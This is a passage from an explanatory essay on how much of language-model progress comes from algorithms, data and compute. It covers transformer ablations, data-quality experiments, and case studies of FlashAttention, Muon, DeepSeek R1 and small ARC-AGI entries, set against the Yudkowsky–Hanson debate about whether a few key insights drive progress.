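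Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in the estimated saving. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a saving of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also warned that they had not observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They mentioned scale-dependence as one reason to distrust the extrapolation, since recent ideas may do little for a network of the size people trained in 2014.

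Ho's team also estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach's team misreports this estimate as 60-fold, probably because the passage in Ho's paper that gives the estimate also cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That comparison includes everything that changed in translation over those three years, not only the architecture. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

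The estimate of 7.2 is for models trained with 10^25 FLOP. For 10^22 FLOP the team got 6.6, so in their model the transformer's advantage barely grows with scale. This is partly a result of their formula, which assumes that the transformer cuts the loss by a fixed percentage and attributes all other improvement to the passage of time. Developers used more compute every year, so if the transformer's advantage grew with compute, much of that growth could have been counted as part of the yearly trend. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the data include models of many sizes in each period, which should in principle separate the two effects, but conceded that time and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

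In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepts an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." The formula wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. Correcting for this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

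Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure by measuring its parts separately. They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights. In each one, they reverted a single component to an older version, retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
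| Adam-style training steps, which adapt to each weight, instead of plain gradient steps | 1.67 |
| Marking word order by rotating queries and keys instead of adding waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, an activation function with a gate | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| A smoother schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Adam dates from before the transformer, but the other changes are the kind of refinement common in papers on language models, and most of them improve efficiency very little. To measure their combined effect, the team built a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 original, by undoing the changes to normalization, the encoding of word order, the activation function and the learning rate all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

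The same thing happened when the team included the step from the LSTM. Multiplying the gains from all the parts predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run far worse than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Testing each part this way would overestimate how much the engine had improved. Similarly, the parts of each of the two transformers suited one another.

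The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many networks. When the team compared individual training runs, the modern transformer's advantage was 2.7-fold over the Retro Transformer and 5.9-fold over the LSTM. The 2.7 figure is much closer to the predicted 3.55, so the parts may interact less than the fitted curves suggest.

On either reading, a decade of changes had reduced the compute needed to train networks of this size by less than tenfold. The team added estimates from other papers for ideas that are hard to test on small networks. They put mixture of experts at no more than twofold, and left out better ways of splitting text into tokens because the evidence was too uncertain. Even with a generous allowance for ideas they had not tested, the total for small networks was no more than a hundredfold, so something else had to explain the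 rest of Ho's 22,000-fold figure.

### The gains that grow with compute

In the second set of experiments, Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly their losses fell. The exponent for this rate was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the Retro Transformer, so all the refinements together hardly changed it. Switching to plain gradient steps made little difference either. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. As the team lowered the loss target, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

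The Chinchilla correction also saves more compute at larger scales, because Kaplan's recipe gets further from the best split between model size and data as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the savings from the published formulas, without training any models. The savings are less than tenfold for most budgets up to 10^24 FLOP and keep growing beyond that. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated two- to fourfold savings for the largest models of their time.

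Extrapolating these results to the compute of 2023, the team gets a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of about 350, the Chinchilla correction a factor of a little under four, and everything else in the calculation, including mixture of experts, a factor of less than three. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 percent.

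These totals have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025, and put the LSTM's disadvantage at 6.3-fold for the easier loss target and 26-fold for the harder one. Ho's essay for Epoch AI uses the earlier figures, as do many online discussions. The earlier 2023 total was about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold, which one reader thought was too close a match to be true. The current total is smaller than theirs by a factor of about 6.5.

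The change in what "algorithmic progress" means matters more than the revision. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger ones. A study that tracks efficiency over time will report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or nearly 40 percent a year, even though nobody has had a new idea since 2018.

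Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a series of modern transformers that use mixture of experts and ever more compute. The series' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of transformers without mixture of experts. Both measurements are correct. So a steady exponential in algorithmic progress could come from one idea whose benefit grows with compute, even though it sounds like the work of many researchers with a constant supply of small ideas.

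### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were so small that eight graphics cards ran the final versions in three days. At a loss of 5.3, the network typically gives the right token a probability of about half a percent, far too low to write a sensible sentence. Ho points out that the team used results from LSTMs trained with less than 10^17 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23 FLOP, and calls this "heroically extrapolating". Experiments this small might not show whether a gain depends on scale in larger models.

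The result is also very sensitive to the LSTM's slope. The fitted curves match the data closely, with an error of at most 0.001 in each exponent, but a better-tuned LSTM might have had a different slope. Gundlach's team therefore widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent. If the curves are held to their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the constants in the formulas stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range is too wide, because it also changes the losses that the team observed. The first range is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty in the total. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case.

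Tuning is a concern because few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach's team began with a well-regarded LSTM recipe from 2017. Removing the dropout it recommended lowered one network's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large gain from one setting suggests that further tuning could help. The team also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version at every size.

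Two other features of the design probably understate the transformer's advantage. The networks saw only 128 tokens at a time, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of a 1,024-token passage. Compute-equivalent gain also measures arithmetic rather than time, so it leaves out the transformer's ability to keep thousands of processors busy at once. An LSTM given a few hundred times the FLOP might match a transformer on paper but take longer than a human lifetime to train.

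Transformers also outperformed LSTMs in Kaplan's much larger experiments. We can safely conclude that the transformer's advantage over the old LSTM grows with compute, but not that it had reached any particular size by 2023.

### How much came from data

Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. both measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which misses most of the value of better training data. A network trained on carefully chosen data may predict random web pages no better than one trained on unselected data, yet answer questions much better.

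Beren Millidge, who has worked in the field, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. Its architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it does vastly better on tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on unsorted web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, written to teach the skills that the tests measure. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure internet forums of 2008, which the tests don't cover.

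Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written training data. Each took in around a billion dollars a year, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. Now companies pay doctors and scientists to write out examples of their reasoning, and networks learn from those. These examples are close to what Hanson meant by content, and thousands of people write them.

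Ho gives DistilBERT as an example of how data can reduce the compute needed for training. This small language model, trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. But the 3 percent excludes the compute needed to train BERT first. Savings like this let others catch up with less compute and do less to improve the strongest models.

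Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. The experimenters picked one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model whose makers published their methods in detail. The oldest dataset was a public copy of GPT-2's training text, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was a collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They combined recipes and datasets at compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP and scored each network on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

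At the largest budget, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The experimenters describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Their compute figures fit this less well. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the parts of the transformer, improvements that look large separately overlap when combined.

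The figure of 12 depends heavily on the tests. Networks trained on a 2020 collection that included medical papers, computer code and court opinions scored much worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages, because little of the collection resembles a multiple-choice question in plain English. "Better" data here means data closer to the test, which is also how Millidge defines quality. Small networks also have little room for useless facts, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. The whole experiment stayed below half the compute of the big transformer of 2017.

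The experimenters warned against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of that work has gone into keeping ever larger training runs from failing, which doesn't help small runs that wouldn't have failed anyway. They also thought their error bars for the recipes were too narrow, because they could only lightly tune each recipe's settings.

These results are consistent with Gundlach's. The September experiment starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest single gain in Gundlach's account. Where the two studies overlap, they roughly agree. Gundlach's team attributes a gain of less than threefold to refinements and mixture of experts, and in the September experiment six years of recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain.

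Improvements in data are also hard to separate from improvements in algorithms. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training data, and that nobody would call its success an improvement in data collection. Similarly, before a model can write useful exercises for its successor, someone has to invent a method for getting them out of it.

### Tenfold since 2018

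Byrnes thinks the evidence shows one large idea and little after it. He credits the transformer with a huge improvement and says developers have always used roughly the right settings for it, apart from the mistake that the Chinchilla paper corrected. Beyond that, he thinks changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. That estimate allows up to threefold for mixture of experts, 1.5-fold for the refinements that Gundlach's team tested and twofold for tricks they didn't test.

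He puts other kinds of progress in four separate categories. The first is changes that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second is the constant work of fitting training to new chips, which he thinks has a ceiling because a chip can't run beyond its full capacity. The third is better data, and the fourth is changes that alter what a model can do without making training cheaper, such as learning from human preferences.

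As a check, Byrnes used Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving, better learning methods for 5, fitting the software to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

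In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was improving efficiency about fourfold a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many worth about 1.2-fold, some about twofold and occasionally one worth tenfold. Byrnes takes this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and doesn't believe it, though he says he has no experience of training language models, and Amodei has a great deal.

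He suspects double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 percent busy, then buys many more, and the time spent exchanging data between them brings that down to 40 percent. Its engineers get it back to 60 percent. Inside the company this counts as a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Published figures support him, since large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' capacity, with no strong upward trend.

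Amodei may still be right about the number of improvements, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic and its rivals no longer publish most of what they find. Another reader of Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not examined, including an optimizer called Muon, which the reader estimated gave a twofold gain by itself. One of Gundlach's coauthors answered that the study covered only ideas up to early 2023. The same reader noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two public model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and that nothing in its paper explained why. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can say whether the books or some unpublished method made the difference.

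Ho's essay for Epoch AI falls between these positions. His best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including data and post-training, raises efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says this guess might change from one day to the next. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs are not very different.

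Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain this, but doubts that either is enough. If gains came mainly from scaling up a few ideas, they should have slowed when compute stopped growing quickly. Instead, models kept improving over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which favors the data explanation. But some of the studies that found very fast progress had tried to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones, which weakens that case. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", which is fair because published estimates of the yearly rate range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their margins of error.

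### What the measurements do to the "few" test

If Gundlach's shares are even roughly right, they support Yudkowsky's side on the "few" test more than any count of papers could. Two changes account for 88 percent of the measured gain in efficiency, and the many later refinements contribute little. Byrnes draws a similar lesson. He thinks people working within one approach to AI quickly get close to the best it allows, so large gains come only from new approaches. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he expects general AI to come from a future approach that will advance very suddenly, but he calls the history of language models weak evidence for it.

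The share credited to "the transformer" also covers several ideas. Gundlach's Retro Transformer has attention, residual connections, layer normalization and separate processing of each word, while the LSTM it is compared with has a single layer. The experiments can't divide the 350-fold gain among those parts. Because the bundle contains perhaps half a dozen ideas, it is compatible with Yudkowsky's guess of about ten insights, but it rules out the stronger claim that one discovery in 2017 produced all the progress.

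The gains from data fit Hanson's view better. Better data produced a 12-fold gain, larger than that from all the refinements to the transformer since 2019. It came from many teams that scraped, sorted and filtered text with steadily better tools, and no single step looks like an insight. People who measure progress by test scores find a great deal of accumulated labor, rather than the few large ideas that people find when they measure loss. Test scores also capture more of what makes a modern language model useful.

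### Whether the transformer was a "missing piece"

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, hardware alone would have taken about a year and a half to match a 7.9-fold gain and about four years to match a 350-fold gain. On this estimate, a field that had kept the LSTM instead of moving to the transformer would have reached the loss of the best 2023 models in about 2027, if anyone had been willing to pay for the compute and had found a way to run so many steps in sequence.

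Four years is a substantial delay, which supports the view that the field lacked an idea as well as chips. But most of the advantage appeared after the idea was public. In 2017 a researcher with a small computer would have seen a saving of less than tenfold. The rest of the advantage came from larger training budgets, which are secondary in the insight model.

The comparison also uses the LSTM of 2017, which researchers would have kept improving. If someone had found the xLSTM or a similar redesign by 2020, the absence of the transformer would have delayed the field by a year or two at most. The measurements are therefore evidence that the field needed some architecture whose loss keeps falling quickly as compute grows, but much weaker evidence that it needed the transformer in particular.

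## What small groups have changed since 2018

To change what the strongest AI systems can do, someone has to find an idea, show that it works in large models, and build a leading model with it. To benefit for long, they also have to stay ahead of anyone who copies them. In the insight model, one small team does all of this. Eight people developed the transformer and tested it on translation, but others used it to build GPT. Since then, small groups have kept finding ideas that the largest developers adopt, but they have usually needed a company's computers to develop those ideas further.

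### The growth of frontier teams

OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT had four authors, and its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 listed more than 500 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000.

Training compute grew much faster. The first GPT took between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is at least 380,000 times as much as the first GPT. Google has not published a figure for Gemini 2.5.

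The number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to how many people its idea needed. Long lists usually include people who prepared data, ran the computers or tested the model for safety, and companies differ in whom they credit. Short lists can understate the number, because two researchers at Google can use software and machines that hundreds of colleagues maintain.

### What past innovations cost to develop

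Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he asked how much compute researchers had used to develop the ideas inside modern language models. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained for the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware used.

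| Innovation | Year | Authors | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| AdamW, now the standard way of choosing training steps | 2017 | 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 2019 | 2 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| SwiGLU, an activation function with a gate | 2020 | 1 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 5 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
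| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 5 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU common in AI data centers. Sixteen of the papers had five or fewer authors. This is good evidence that small groups can find useful ideas, often without a giant computer.

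However, only seven of the 36 innovations came from universities. A short author list can also be misleading. The five people in the last row of the table, most of them at Meta, used more compute to test their idea than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

Barnett counts nine innovations as needing almost no compute, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Many of these still needed a large machine. Researchers testing ways to split a model across thousands of processors need access to those processors, even if only briefly. One such project used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

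Barnett also found that the compute behind a new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations with negligible compute. The computing that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments roughly doubled every year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take hardware equal to 1,000 H100s and about 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the compute used to train GPT-3 but still far less than a frontier model needs.

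These figures understate the compute that went into these ideas. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests at larger scale. He couldn't include anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret, and he left out everything developers do after pre-training. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments. The list also contains only ideas that Meta or DeepSeek eventually chose, so it omits any good ideas that nobody with a large computer tried.

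### Gains that small computers hide

A group with a small computer may overlook an idea whose benefit grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms might do worse than existing ones on small computers but better on large ones.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's authors, published multi-query attention alone in 2019. When a transformer writes text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, separately for each attention head. Shazeer let all the heads share one set, so a model with 64 heads stores only a sixty-fourth as much. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, he tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important only when models grew large enough to strain memory. Llama 3 uses a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values.

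*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help far more with a lot of compute from those that help about equally at any scale. In its experiments with small networks, the second type gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. A small group can find such innovations and measure their effects correctly, but their combined gain is much smaller than Gundlach's estimate for the transformer alone.

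The largest developers also benefit most from ideas whose gains grow with compute. Gundlach estimates that someone training with 10^16 FLOP in 2023 may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the roughly 32-fold everyone gained from cheaper chips over ten years. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023, the estimated gain from algorithms was 3,360-fold, and the largest developers were already using far more compute than that. A small group that publishes such an idea may therefore be among those who benefit least from it.

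A group can partly get around this problem by training networks of several small sizes and checking whether the new design improves faster than the old one as compute grows. Gundlach's team detected the transformer's faster improvement this way with only eight graphics cards. But the team already knew that the transformer had succeeded, and its estimate of the gain at large scale was still very uncertain. A group testing an unproven design would have to persuade someone to pay for a large training run based on such an extrapolation.

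### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and four colleagues published in 2022, shows how much a university group can do when an idea can be tested without a large training run. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention head computes 64 million scores. A graphics card has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its processors. Standard attention programs wrote all the scores to the main memory and read them back several times, so the processors spent much of their time waiting for data.

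Dao's group avoided this by working through the text in blocks and keeping running totals. In the earlier example of "the river bank", the exponentials of the three scores were 1, 16.9 and 4.1, and the values for water were 0, 4 and 2. After the first two words, the program has a total weight of 17.9 and a weighted sum of 16.9 × 4 = 67.6. The third word raises these to 22.0 and 75.8. Dividing the sum by the weight gives 3.45, the same answer as before, and the program never has to store the whole row of scores. The real program also rescales its totals so that the exponentials don't become too large for the computer.

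FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, so the group did not have to train a huge model to show that it doesn't make models worse. The group reported training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used program did. Barnett estimates that the experiments used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, on hardware equal to between two and three H100s. Meta used FlashAttention in Llama 3, and the method is now a standard part of the software for training and running transformers.

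FlashAttention shows almost no gain on the usual measure of algorithmic progress, compute-equivalent gain, because that measure counts arithmetic and FlashAttention does about the same amount. Such measures can therefore miss some of what small groups contribute. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had published a memory-saving way to compute attention about six months before Dao's group published FlashAttention. Dao's group fitted the computation closely to the way a graphics card moves data.

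### Muon

Muon is a newer way of turning gradients into training steps. Keller Jordan introduced it in October 2024, and his software page, *Muon optimizer*, lists seven authors. It is probably the best recent example of an idea that came from outside the large companies and changed how developers train very large models.

The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, so each training step is a matrix of small changes. Jordan noticed that a few patterns of change usually dominate these matrices, and suspected that networks learn too little from the weaker patterns. Muon makes all the patterns in a step about equally strong. Suppose one pattern is ten times as strong as another. Muon first scales their strengths to 0.995 and 0.0995, then puts each strength x through this formula five times:

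3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The results are about 0.70 and 0.71. In practice, the computer applies the formula to the whole matrix using only multiplication and addition, which graphics cards do very quickly.

People had tried similar methods. One group equalized the patterns in a different type of network in 2015. Another tried it on ordinary networks in 2022, but a well-tuned standard method beat theirs. Jordan's version was much faster to compute, and it averaged over recent gradients before equalizing instead of after.

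He tested Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Muon made training 1.35 times as fast as the previous record, and the next 12 records, set by seven researchers, also used it. This is stronger evidence than the usual comparison in a research paper, where researchers may tune the old method carelessly, because anyone who could have matched Muon by tuning AdamW could have taken the record. The group also used Muon to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to the level of GPT-2 in 10 hours, compared with 13.3 hours using AdamW. One member, Yuchen Jin, provided most of the computing.

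Jordan did not know whether Muon would work in much larger runs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave the first substantial answer in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 28 authors. The company found that the original method's advantage shrank as it trained larger models on more tokens. Some of the weights kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them accurately.

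The team fixed this with weight decay, an old method that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It also adjusted the size of each matrix's updates to the matrix's shape, and wrote software to run Muon across many processors. The software was difficult to write because Muon needs a whole matrix in one place, while developers of large models spread each matrix over many chips.

With these changes, Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. Moonshot then used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens, using about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Partway through training, the team compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. The Muon model solved 37.2 percent of one set of programming problems, and the AdamW model solved 29.3 percent. The two were almost level on MMLU, and the AdamW model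 was slightly better on one reasoning test.

A twofold gain may be too optimistic for the largest runs. In Moonshot's fitted formulas, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.052 with Muon and C^−0.054 with AdamW, where C is compute. Taken literally, these exponents mean that Muon's gain shrinks by about 8 percent each time compute grows tenfold. The exponents are rounded, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller or larger, but they don't suggest that Muon's advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did.

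Other researchers disagree about the size of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the best new methods were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with under a billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) offers a likely reason for the conflict. The gain lasts only if developers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grows, and the usual rules for this work badly with Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion weights, and its advantage grew when the models processed more text per step.

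Muon also takes some computing time. In an NVIDIA test on 256 graphics cards, the model's own calculations ran about 2 percent slower with Muon than with AdamW. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that the slowdown would be larger for a model like the largest Llama 3, because existing software would make many processors repeat the same work.

Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon quickly. In 2025, Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4 because it made training faster and more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that treats each attention head separately, and says the makers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found it helpful. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes Muon with both Jordan's and Moonshot's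 ways of setting the step size.

Seven people found a simple idea that very large training runs now depend on. But even Moonshot estimates only a twofold gain from it, which a rival could match by buying twice as many chips. The original version also worked less well as models grew, and it took a company with a large cluster to find out why. Jordan's group published everything, so it never had a lead over rivals.

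### Reasoning training and DeepSeek

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, in September 2024. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI showed that results improved with more training and with more time spent on each answer, but published few details of the method.

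DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, and the company described its method openly. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks them. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of the push depends on how unusual a score is within its group:

push = (score − group's average score)/group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of −0.58. If the model always solves a problem, every push is zero, and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy. In one experiment, DeepSeek used only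 this kind of training to raise a model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

The idea behind reasoning training can be described in a page. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that going from a conventional to a reasoning model is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Such a large gain from a simple idea makes reasoning training the strongest candidate for a key insight since the transformer.

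How well reinforcement learning works also depends heavily on the starting model. When DeepSeek applied the same training directly to an open model with 32 billion weights, the model scored only 47 percent on AIME. Training the same model to copy R1's written reasoning instead brought its score to 72.6 percent, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. A small group that tried reinforcement learning on mathematics with small models in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't worth much.

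People often cite DeepSeek as proof that a small team can match the largest companies. It fits Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario well in one respect, since it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, the first of the four backers he listed. It was also small for a frontier developer, with perhaps 200 employees at the time, and the R1 report names about as many authors.

But DeepSeek had substantial computing resources. It trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run at an assumed rental price, and left out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the true number could be much lower.

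Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. R1 still took about 13 times as much compute as GPT-3. DeepSeek also knew before R1 appeared that reasoning training worked, because OpenAI had already shown it.

### Two small entries on ARC-AGI

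ARC-AGI is a series of tests made up of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes little knowledge, so small groups have a better chance on ARC-AGI than on most other tests.

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model as sole author. It has only two layers and about 7 million weights, roughly one hundred-thousandth as many as the largest open language models. The network starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and then repeats the process. Because it reuses the same weights each time, a very small network can do a long calculation on a puzzle.

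Jolicoeur-Martineau reported a score of about 45 percent on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 37 and 5 percent. Training took about three days on four H100s, which a university department or even a determined individual could afford. The result somewhat supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that people use their hardware badly, because a better design beat a vastly larger model.

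However, the comparison is less favorable to the small network than it looks, because that network trained on almost nothing but these puzzles, while Google disclosed no special training on them for Gemini. The small network's training data included the worked examples from the puzzles it was later tested on, along with many rotated and recolored copies. It can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. It also can't read a question, write a sentence or apply what it learned from these grids to Sudoku, so Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for that. Adding layers made it perform worse because it overfitted the small dataset. Nobody has yet shown that the design becomes more general with more data and compute, as the transformer did.

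Johan Land, by contrast, trained no model. In January 2026 he scored about 73 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that sends each puzzle to several companies' models, including GPT-5.2. The program prompts them to solve the puzzle in different ways, such as reasoning in words or writing code, and then uses models to judge the candidate answers. The best single model at the time scored about 54 percent. Land's program cost about $39 per puzzle, more than twice as much as that model.

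An individual had beaten every company on a well-known test. But nearly all of the ability came from models that those companies had spent enormous sums to train, and Land contributed a better way to use them. His lead ended in February, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent without his program. People who build on companies' models can show what those models can do, sometimes before the companies do, but the next model may make their work unnecessary.

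### How long a lead lasts

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers whether companies with less compute can keep up with the leaders by finding better ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Ho doubts that they will find ideas faster than the leaders. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on final training runs, so a company with ten times the compute can test far more ideas. It can also pay more for researchers. But a poorer company has more reason to gamble on an unusual design that might save compute, because it loses less if a run fails.

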